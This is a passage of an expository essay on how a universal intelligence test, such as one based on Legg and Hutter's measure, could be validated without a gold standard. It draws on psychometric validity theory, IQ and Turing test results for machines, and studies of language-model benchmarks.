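# Validating a universal intelligence test without a gold standard: the role of theory and of consistency checks

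## Universal intelligence tests and the missing standard of comparison

A universal intelligence test is meant to measure any agent, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, on a single scale that does not use humans as the standard. Most proposals come from computer science. Their best-known theoretical basis is the universal intelligence measure, which Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence* as a definition of intelligence for arbitrary machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) explain in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that a universal test keeps the task the same for every subject and changes only the interface. For example, a person might look at coloured squares and press keys, while a program reads and writes symbols.

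Such a test is hard to validate, and a comparison with medicine shows why. Suppose a laboratory develops a blood test for a cancer and gives it to 200 patients who also have a biopsy. Pathologists find cancer in 80 of them. The blood test flagged 72 of those 80, so it catches 90 percent of cases. It also flagged 12 of the 120 patients without cancer, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The biopsy is the gold standard, an independently trusted measurement of the same property that can be used to check a new test. A gold standard need not be perfect, since a biopsy needle can miss a tumour, but doctors must have reasons to trust it that don't depend on the blood test.

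There is no gold standard like the biopsy for intelligence in an arbitrary machine, and even for people there is only a partial substitute. The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and its scores predicted how children did at school, so psychologists had an outside outcome to check them against. Animals don't go to school, and Legg and Hutter point out that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Neither school marks nor offspring can be used to check a test of a chess program or a chatbot. Designers of universal tests therefore rely on a theory of why the quantity they measure is intelligence, and on checks that the scores behave as the theory and common judgement suggest they should. Psychologists use the term construct validity when they discuss how far such support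 can go.

### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they borrow a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. The agent chooses actions, and after each one its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Since the reward may come from winning a game or solving a puzzle, this one goal can stand in for many others. The agent also does not have to understand instructions, which a tester cannot count on a machine or a dog to do.

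Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. The coin-tossing apparatus is the environment, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds, while 0 and 2 win a quarter each. The best guess may change if both coins are biased. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, guessing 2 wins 64 percent of rounds and guessing 1 wins only 32 percent. Guessing 2 becomes better than guessing 1 once each coin's chance of heads exceeds two thirds. Always guessing 1 is a good rule for fair coins, but a more intelligent player keeps track of the results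 and changes its guess when they warrant it.

The framework does not specify how the agent works inside. Formally, an agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. Both a program and a person pushing buttons fit this definition.

The next step is to score one agent in one environment. The score is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ, called its value and written V(π, μ). A game that pays a dollar a round forever has no finite total, so Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 then has a value of 1/2, one that always guesses 2 has 1/4, and one that guesses at random has 1/3.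 Because these rewards shrink so quickly, an agent that needs ten rounds to notice that the coins are biased has less than a thousandth of the reward left to earn. The measure also includes environments that give out their rewards more slowly.

### The formula

The formal version replaces "a wide range of environments" with every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, which requires a measure of simplicity.

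Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it by looping a trillion times and writing 0 each time. The shortest program for a string of a trillion coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the string. Program length depends on the language, so the definition has to fix a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. Changing the reference machine alters the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter concede that the change can still affect the relative standing of two agents.

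To apply this to environments, they number all the computable ones and take the complexity of an environment to be that of its number. With K(μ) for the complexity of environment μ, the universal intelligence of agent π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in one environment, and so expresses its ability to achieve the goal set there. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each additional bit of program length halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has roughly a millionth. The sign Σ adds up the weighted results. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, and for that reason the weights together cannot exceed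 1. Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1 for every agent.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its value is very high in the chess environment. But encoding the rules of chess takes a fairly long program, and if that program were 1,000 bits long, even perfect play could add no more than 2^(−1000) to the total. Deep Blue gets almost no reward in nearly every other environment, including trivially easy ones. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low, far below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

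### Why the definition is not yet a test

Υ is incomputable because it depends on K. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some object requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop and print the object. Legg and Hutter therefore offer Υ only as a definition, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also class it as a measure or definition "but not a test".

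A test is a finite procedure that someone can carry out. Legg and Hutter sketch a possible test that would generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, run the agent in it, and combine the results with weights that depend on the environment's complexity. The tester would need to replace Kolmogorov complexity, K, with something computable, such as Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. Shane Legg and Joel Veness later built such a test, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

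Legg and Hutter defend the gap between definition and test by analogy with randomness in mathematics. On a standard definition, an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can look for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians check for a long list of them. A sequence may pass every check and still contain a pattern. If passing the checks were the definition, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that counted as random. They argue that it is better to keep the definition clean and accept that tests approximate it.

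The parallel with testing a random number generator works well for the relation between Υ and a test of Υ. It helps less with whether Υ is intelligence, because people strongly dispute the definition of intelligence but don't dispute the definition of randomness when they test a generator. Validating a universal test therefore requires showing both that it estimates Υ well and that Υ can rightly be called intelligence. There is no gold standard for either claim. No one can look up an agent's true Υ to compare with the test result, and a person who could would still want a reason to call that number intelligence.

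### IQ tests

The human IQ test is the most obvious substitute for a gold standard. In 2011, after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed that psychologists assemble a battery of tests to measure its IQ. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that a much simpler program had already taken up that challenge.

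*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a third-year undergraduate project, a program of about 960 lines of Perl with a list of 25,143 words. The program used keywords to identify a question's type, then applied a rule for that type. For a number series, it tried arithmetic and geometric progressions, Fibonacci sequences and a few other stock patterns. When a question asked for letters to finish one word and start another, as in "wi..nt", it searched the word list for letters that fit, such as "re". It averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100, and scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of them.

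The figures should be discounted somewhat. The program had no method for matrices, picture questions, odd-one-out questions or several other common types. When it could not attempt a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for blind guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read. On the remaining three tests it scored 59, 60 and 84, a spread that would be very odd in a person. Sanghi and Dowe attributed the low scores to questions on general knowledge and language.

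Even so, the program undermines the use of IQ scores as a gold standard for machines. Under such a standard, a score near 100 should mean roughly the same in a machine as in a person, but this program reached it with a handful of rules for series and word fragments. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests assume the test-taker "is not simply a collection of specialised algorithms" for IQ questions, which is false of this program. The assumption doesn't need checking in people, because someone who continues number series well can generally also follow an argument or find the way home. The test questions are useful because performance on them indicates these broader abilities.

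The tests heavy in language did expose the program, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect that broadening the battery would end in something like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Testers would keep the items that machines still fail and replace them whenever programmers caught up. Those items would distinguish people from current machines but would not necessarily measure intelligence well. They also raise a problem that no choice of items removes, which is that an IQ is a position within a human population, and machines have no population in which to be average. A programmer can build a machine that fails the items people find easy and solves the ones they find hard, so an item's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

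IQ results are also hard to interpret for modern language models, which are not collections of hand-written rules. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, and gave them to six models of the 2024 generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension (the 99.9th percentile of people) and 81 on perceptual reasoning (the 10th), which was the highest perceptual reasoning score of the six. The other five fell below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning but did extremely well on verbal and memory tasks.

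Newer models are much stronger. On a harder battery that the same researchers wrote for machines (the AIQ Benchmark, unrelated to Legg and Veness's AIQ test), Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than fifty times the odds of a right answer that Gemini 1.5 Flash had. The levels in the first experiment are therefore out of date, but it is still difficult to read such levels as an IQ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's levels of 145 and 81 average 113, which would be a respectable score for a person but describes the model poorly at either kind of task. Psychologists can sum up a person in one number because human abilities tend to rise and fall together, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubt that anyone knows whether this holds for machines. The harder battery also supports their point about difficulty. Its vocabulary items were meant to get harder by using rarer English words, but all of them were about equally easy for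 the models.

### Human judges

Another possibility is to let people judge whether a machine is intelligent. In the imitation game that Alan Turing described in 1950, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot tell.

The judge in a Turing test assesses how closely a player resembles a human being. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) calls it a test of "humanity" rather than intelligence, and Legg and Hutter note that a machine does well to fake typing errors and pretend that it cannot do sums quickly. Knowing too much can count against a player. In one contest, a judge took a human participant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The outcome also depends on the judge. Hernández-Orallo observes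 that when an imitator fools a judge, the result alone does not show whether the imitator was good or the judge was bad.

Language models have now passed versions of the test, which makes the objection easier to examine. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that in a three-party test run by the university's researchers, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. The model had been given a prompt describing a persona to adopt, and its success rate dropped sharply without that prompt. The prompt changed how the model came across, which is what the judges were responding to, but it is implausible that it made the model much more intelligent.

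The rules of the game also matter. Kaber, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and only one of their participants failed to identify the language model. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), by contrast, a model passed in Finnish, a setting the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is too few games to show that judges do no better than chance. But even with larger samples, none of these experiments would measure intelligence on a scale that could also include a dog, or a machine that reasons well but converses poorly.

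### Success at chosen tasks

The remaining option is to test agents on useful tasks instead of conversation. One could count an agent's successes at playing chess, answering quiz questions and sorting photographs. This works well for many purposes, and a hospital that wants a program to read X-rays should test it on X-rays. Measuring intelligence this way is harder, because somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

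Tasks chosen in the past as tests of intelligence have not lasted. Chess once seemed to demand intelligence, but Deep Blue played it at championship level and could do nothing else. Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle of "challenge-solve-and-replace" in AI benchmarks: researchers set a task that people still do better, machines catch up, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the data, and researchers replace the task with a harder one. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a set of language tasks, in this way. Comparison with human performance does not supply the missing scale either. One program scored 999,990 points at Pac-Man, against an estimated 266,330 for the best human play, but the game's designers chose the points arbitrarily, so a score nearly four times as high does not mean the program was four times as good. In image recognition, people supply the labels that count as correct, so it is unclear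 what a better-than-human score means.

Some researchers have tried to make the list systematic. Hassan Masum and colleagues proposed rating AI systems across a broad range of tasks by pairwise comparison, as in chess rankings, but acknowledged that choosing the tasks and quantifying their breadth and importance remained an open problem. Legg and Hutter regard this as one of the central problems in constructing any intelligence test, and consider the proposal incomplete without a solution to it. Their own solution is to include every computable task and weight the tasks according to their complexity. This removes the need for a committee to draw up the list, but the weights still have to be justified by argument, because there is no independent measurement of intelligence to check them against.

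## What makes a test valid when no criterion exists

Psychologists faced the lack of a gold standard long before computer scientists did. No biopsy can confirm that a person is anxious or intelligent, so psychologists had to work out what else could count as evidence that a test measures anxiety or intelligence. Their terms and disagreements also apply to universal intelligence tests.

### Four properties of a test

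GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems for testing language models, shows how the main terms differ. A problem of this kind might describe a baker who makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and gives away half of the rest. The model has to work out how many rolls are left, and only the exact answer, 13, counts as correct.

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model might solve 80 percent of the problems on one run and 79 percent on the next. If the second figure were 55 percent, a user could learn little from either score.

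Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions fairly sample the subject they are supposed to cover. GSM8K would be a poor sample of grade-school mathematics if every problem were about money. Its creators gave the problem writers varied prompts to start from, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside outcome that the tester accepts as showing the property. For example, a company that wants to sell a homework helper could record how often each of several models solves the problems that pupils send in, and check whether the models with higher GSM8K scores solve more of them. Psychologists call this predictive validity if the outcome comes after the test, and concurrent validity if the two come at about the same time.

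Construct validity concerns whether the answers reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. The GSM8K paper describes its problems as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. A model might reach a correct answer by reasoning, or it might have seen the same problem in its training data. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems had appeared in training data. A model that has memorised the answers gets the same high score every time, and the problems are still a fair sample of grade-school mathematics, but the score overstates how well the model reasons.

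A universal test depends heavily on construct validity. Its designers want to interpret a score as the amount of intelligence in any agent, but they have no separate measure to compare it with, as a school test can be compared with pupils' homework.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws

The term construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that testers need construct validation when neither an outside outcome nor an agreed body of content fully captures what they want to measure. Without it, testers would have to check each criterion against a more ultimate one, without end.

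Often the supposed criterion is no better than the test. For example, researchers might check a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than the patient's test answers. If several tests and the psychiatrist tend to agree, they probably all measure something in common, but the agreement gives no reason to treat the psychiatrist as the authority.

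Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the alternative with an invented test, X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, that figure is all the evidence needed. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. In further studies, X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

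This reasoning relies on a theory of how anxious people behave. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. The laws in which a construct occurs give it its meaning, so to say what anxiety is, we have to state the laws that involve it. At least some of those laws must involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

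Physicists can justifiably speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although they cannot measure the two in the same way, because physical theory ties both procedures to one quantity. A universal test also uses different procedures for different subjects, because the interface changes. But many well-confirmed laws connect temperature to other things. Although Υ has an exact definition, few confirmed laws connect it to anything else that people observe in humans, animals and machines.

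Cronbach and Meehl accept that a young construct will have a sketchy network, but warn that its meaning is then "disturbingly loose". They also argue that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist counts only overt assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test works may convince the other that it does not. The same could happen with intelligence. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new things will discount a language model's high score if it comes from stored knowledge, while someone who counts knowledge as part of intelligence will not.

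A theoretical network can grow from a crude criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers deserved attention because they roughly agreed with it. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and touch was no longer the standard. Binet's test developed in a similar way. Psychologists first valued it because it tended to match teachers' judgements, but by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for what had misled the teachers.

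Common judgement about which machines are more capable could serve as a rough first guide for a universal test, as touch did for the thermometer, and a good test might later correct it. But people came to trust the thermometer over touch because it revealed regularities that touch could not, and a universal test would likewise need to reveal regularities that common judgement cannot.

### When a prediction fails

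Suppose a tester expects an agent that plans ahead to score higher than one that considers only its next reward, but the two agents tie. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations for such a result. The test may not measure intelligence. The theory may be wrong, perhaps because planning helps little in most of the environments the test uses. Or the experiment may have been poorly designed, for example if every run ended before planning could raise the agent's score.

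The tie does not show which explanation is right. Cronbach and Meehl describe the researcher's choice between explanations as a gamble that should depend on how much other evidence supports the test and how much supports the theory. When one is well established, the researcher can reasonably blame the other. Universal intelligence tests are in a weaker position because both the tests and the theory behind them are still in question.

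Researchers who are free to choose an explanation could protect any test from any result, so Cronbach and Meehl set conditions. A researcher who changes the theory or the test to fit a surprising result must gather new data to check the revised version. They allow a developer to think privately, "so much the worse for the theory", but warn that this leads to delusion unless the developer then works with a better theory. For people who use the test, the burden of proof stays on the test.

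A successful prediction supports every assumption behind it, including the assumption that the test measures the construct. But it does not prove that assumption, because a different set of assumptions might have led to the same prediction.

### Validity as cause and effect

Correlations can match a theory's predictions even when a test does not measure what it is meant to. In a primary school, shoe size would correlate with scores in arithmetic, reading and vocabulary, because children's feet grow and their skills improve as they get older. Shoe size is still not a measure of arithmetic ability, because differences in that ability do not cause differences in shoe size.

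Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity by the causal link that is missing in such cases. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it "causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". Correlations are still useful for finding out whether a test is valid. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl could point out that the shoe-size correlation would disappear among children of the same age, which is the kind of negative evidence Cronbach and Meehl recommend collecting. But for Borsboom and colleagues, correlations never make a test valid.

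Their definition sets a high standard for a universal test. Its first condition requires an attribute that people, dogs and programs all have in different amounts. There may be no such attribute. What makes a dog good at finding food may have little in common with what makes a program good at chess, even though people call both intelligence.

The causal condition raises a difficulty specific to Υ, which is a weighted sum of the rewards an agent can expect. An agent's Υ does not cause its reward in any one environment, just as a football team's goal total for the season does not cause its goals in any one match. The reward comes from whatever enables the agent to learn and choose well. A test could therefore estimate Υ accurately from a fair sample of environments and still not be a valid test of intelligence under this definition. To satisfy the definition, the designer would have to show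 that some common attribute produces high rewards in very different agents, and that this attribute is intelligence.

### Validity as a property of interpretations

Borsboom and colleagues were arguing against the dominant view in educational and psychological testing, that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores. Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described validity as a property of the meaning of test scores and not of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, also applies validation to interpretations and uses. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, follow the same view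 and treat the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect.

On this view, one GSM8K score can show that a model is good at grade-school word problems without showing that it reasons well in general. The results of a universal test can also be read in several ways. The test records are enough to show that one agent collected more reward than another in a certain sample of environments. The claim that this agent has a higher Υ also requires evidence that the sample represents the full range of environments. The conclusion that it is more intelligent requires the theory as well.

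Messick identifies two general threats to an interpretation of test scores. One is that the test leaves out part of the construct. A universal test whose environments all end after ten steps would miss the ability to learn slowly and plan far ahead. The other is that something irrelevant affects the scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge deserves. The interface of a universal test can have the same effect. A dog may do badly because it cannot tell the colours apart, and a program because it returns its answers in the wrong format. Irrelevant features can also raise scores, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know.

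Messick also considers the social consequences of using a test when judging its validity. By that standard, a government that used a universal test to decide which AI systems needed stricter supervision would have to examine the effects of doing so.

*Whose consensus is it anyway?* traces many of the conceptual problems in this field to two meanings of the word validity. Calling a test valid can be a factual claim that it measures what its makers say it measures, or a judgment that a particular interpretation of its scores is justified. The dispute is therefore partly about words. Messick and Kane's approach helps separate modest claims from ambitious ones, and a universal test may well support some of the modest claims. But "this score measures the agent's intelligence" is also an interpretation, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify it without reason to believe that the test does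 measure intelligence.

### Defining intelligence as what the test measures

One way to avoid the problem is to define intelligence as whatever an intelligence test measures. Defining a property by the procedure for measuring it is called operationalism. The best-known statement of this view of intelligence comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

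Boring observed that people differ widely on an intelligence test, that their scores change little when they repeat it, and that a different test puts them in roughly the same order. He concluded that measurable intelligence had to be defined "at the start" as the capacity to do well on the tests, until further research allowed psychologists to extend the definition. He called the definition narrow and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence".

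Boring also saw that the definition did not automatically extend to animals. An animal's performance in a maze depends partly on a special ability, and he would not count the maze as an intelligence test in his sense unless researchers found the right correlation. A universal test faces the same problem. The journalist Walter Lippmann had written in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that intelligence tests differ from rulers and scales, because people know how to isolate length and weight whether they are measuring soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. A universal test would have to isolate intelligence in the same way across different kinds of subjects.

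Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) defend Boring's definition in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. Their argument starts from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The traditional explanation is that a single factor, called g, affects performance on all of them. In their alternative, the mutualism model, abilities such as memory and language help each other develop as a child grows up, so the scores correlate even though no common factor produces them.

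If the mutualism model is right, an IQ is an index like the Dow Jones, which summarises the prices of a group of shares but does not cause them. An index has no single correct set of components. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that the choice of subtests is practical and that the best intelligence test is the one that best predicts success at school, at work or in society. They suggest that the number of books a person owns could be part of it. Borsboom co-wrote both this paper and the 2004 definition, and the two are compatible. If no attribute called intelligence causes the scores, the tests do not measure one, and the word "measure" applies only loosely.

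An operational definition of intelligence is reasonable for IQ tests, but using one for a universal test would sacrifice a great deal. People share schools and labour markets, so psychologists can choose subtests that predict success there. A person, a crow and a chess program have no comparable outcome in common. Two designers could therefore choose different environments, rank the same agents in opposite orders and both be right by definition, but neither could claim to have found out which agent was more intelligent. *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008) argues more generally that operational definitions support conclusions only about how well people perform some kind of task.

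Υ resembles an index, but Legg and Hutter justify its environments and weights by theory rather than by predictive value. If the theory is sound, Υ has a stronger claim to measure intelligence than an arbitrary index does, but that claim depends entirely on the theory.

### Five kinds of consistency check

Claiming more than an operational definition allows requires evidence that the scores behave as a measure of intelligence should. The consistency checks available for universal tests fall into five kinds.

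| Check | What the tester does | What would count against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tests very simple agents, such as one that acts at random, whose results are predictable | The random agent does well, or its score differs from the calculated value |
| Expected order | Compares agents that people already believe differ in ability | The agent believed to be less capable scores higher |
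| Stability under changed settings | Changes something that should not matter, such as the labels on the buttons | Scores or rankings change a lot |
| Response to added resources | Gives an agent more memory, training or computing time | The score does not improve where the theory implies that it should |
| Agreement with other tests | Gives the same agents another intelligence test | The two sets of scores are unrelated |

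Baseline checks are the easiest to interpret. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, an agent that guesses at random should earn a third of the available reward on average. If it earned 45 percent over many thousands of games, the test program would almost certainly have a fault. Passing such a check is only weak evidence that the test measures intelligence, because any correctly programmed game would pass it.

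An expected-order check resembles what Cronbach and Meehl call a study of group differences. Their example is a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, validated by showing that churchgoers scored differently from other people. Finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire, even though attendance was not the criterion, since some people go to church without enthusiasm. Scores can also match the expected differences too closely. Children's reasoning improves with age, but Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence question that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school. Likewise, a universal test that always agreed with popular opinion about machines would add nothing to that opinion.

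Judging a test's stability requires a theory that predicts which changes should not affect scores. New button labels should not affect an agent that learns what the buttons do, but longer runs should improve its score because it has more time to learn. High stability can therefore be evidence for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory, as Cronbach and Meehl say.

Adding resources is closer to an experiment, since the tester changes the agent and observes the effect on its score. This makes it especially relevant to the causal definition of validity, although giving a program more memory is not the same as giving it more intelligence. The kind of resource also matters. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching for mental tests. Scores should rise if coaching improves pupils' intellectual work at school, but a rise counts against the test if coaching improves only their test-taking.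 Training an agent on the same environments that a universal test uses is coaching that improves only test-taking.

Agreement with other tests is informative when the tests have different weaknesses. If two tests disagree, either could be flawed, or intelligence may not be a single thing. Researchers now run such correlation studies on AI benchmarks. For all five kinds of check, a pass is stronger evidence if the test would have been likely to fail had it measured something else.

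### What benchmark designers do in practice

Bean and colleagues examined how much support designers of language-model benchmarks provide for such interpretations. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that were clearly unsuitable, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

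The reviewers found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 percent were contested, meaning the target had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of their target. Cronbach and Meehl's warning about people who use the same word for different constructs would apply to the rest.

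Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted. About a third (35.2 percent) compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar, which is the weakest form of agreement check. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead would appear again in a second run.

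These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting to a conference. But the main finding would still hold if the percentages were off by a few points. Most of these benchmarks aim at something much narrower than intelligence in any possible agent.

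Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the target precisely, keeping unrelated skills from affecting the score, checking whether models have already seen the questions, and studying the errors models make. They apply these to GSM8K and find it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, and want to know how much of the difficulty comes from reading the problems and how much from reasoning about them.

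## The argument from theory: how an informal definition becomes a measure

When Legg and Hutter presented Υ at conferences, some people complained that an equation for intelligence had to be wrong, while others complained that this one was obviously right and did little more than restate reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter replied that an equation is not enough without an argument that what it describes is intelligence.

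They offer three arguments. They derive the equation step by step from definitions that experts have given, they show that it puts simple agents in a sensible order, and they connect it to a theory of optimal agents. The derivation matters most, because they rest the validity of Υ on it. If the informal definition is reasonable and each step holds, they say, the result can reasonably count as a formal definition of intelligence. They do not number their premises, but the derivation needs these five:

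1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. A reward signal can stand for any goal.
3. A "wide range" means all computable environments with a limit on total reward.
4. Simpler environments deserve more weight.
5. An agent's internal workings and computing costs do not matter.

### The choice of expert definitions

Legg and Hutter begin with ten definitions, mostly from psychologists. One calls intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and another the ability to solve new problems. They find three common features: an individual interacts with an environment; it can succeed or fail, which implies a goal; and the emphasis on learning implies that it does not fully know the environment in advance. Together, these features give the informal definition.

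They chose these ten definitions for their similar perspective, so the agreement among them isn't evidence that experts in general agree. They also discuss definitions that look different. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, lists reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. They answer that these abilities all help an agent achieve goals, so their own definition covers them without naming them. Another definition equates intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. They ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and conclude that knowledge counts only if the agent can use it.

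This reply does not resolve one difference. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, while many experts mean the capacities themselves. Even among the ten, Binet describes "a fundamental faculty" and another psychologist describes a set of cognitive capacities that lead to successful adaptation. The difference matters under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity, because by that definition a test could measure the capacities but not their effect.

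Later evidence does not show a consensus either. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a survey of researchers and engineers in which 56 percent agreed with the most popular of nine definitions. That definition describes a system that adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources, a condition that Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out. Their starting definition is a reasonable choice, but it does not settle what experts mean by "intelligence".

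### Reward as a stand-in for goals

An agent with no goal might be intelligent, but nobody could observe its intelligence, so Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent a goal. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, adds that people can design environments intended to reward creativity or pattern recognition. An agent that did well in many of them would need to have those abilities, or at least appear to. Alexander stresses the word "intended", because assuming that such an environment actually rewards creativity would beg the question.

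Υ does not require a single number to represent all of a person's goals, because one environment can reward finding food, another finding shelter, and others every possible trade-off between the two. This addresses the objection that a single number seems a poor model of what a person wants, since people have several goals that cannot replace one another. Sleep, for example, does not satisfy hunger. However, Υ omits the choice of goals, since the tester always sets them. This matters to anyone who thinks that recognising a worthwhile problem is part of intelligence.

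Adding up rewards also requires deciding how much to value patience. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer 36. The explorer moves ahead after 640 rounds. A common solution is to shrink each future reward by a fixed factor per round, but a factor of 0.95 produces an agent that looks only about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require looking further. The cap on total reward avoids the need to choose a factor, because each environment's schedule of rewards determines how much an agent gains by being patient.

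Allowing punishments would require another decision, about how to weigh risk. Alexander imagines an agent that stops playing as soon as it has earned one point. It avoids later losses but gives up later gains, and whether it is more intelligent than an agent that plays on depends on how much risk one is willing to take. Υ has no negative rewards, but it uses expected totals, which treat a guaranteed half point and a 50% chance of one point as equally good.

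### All computable environments

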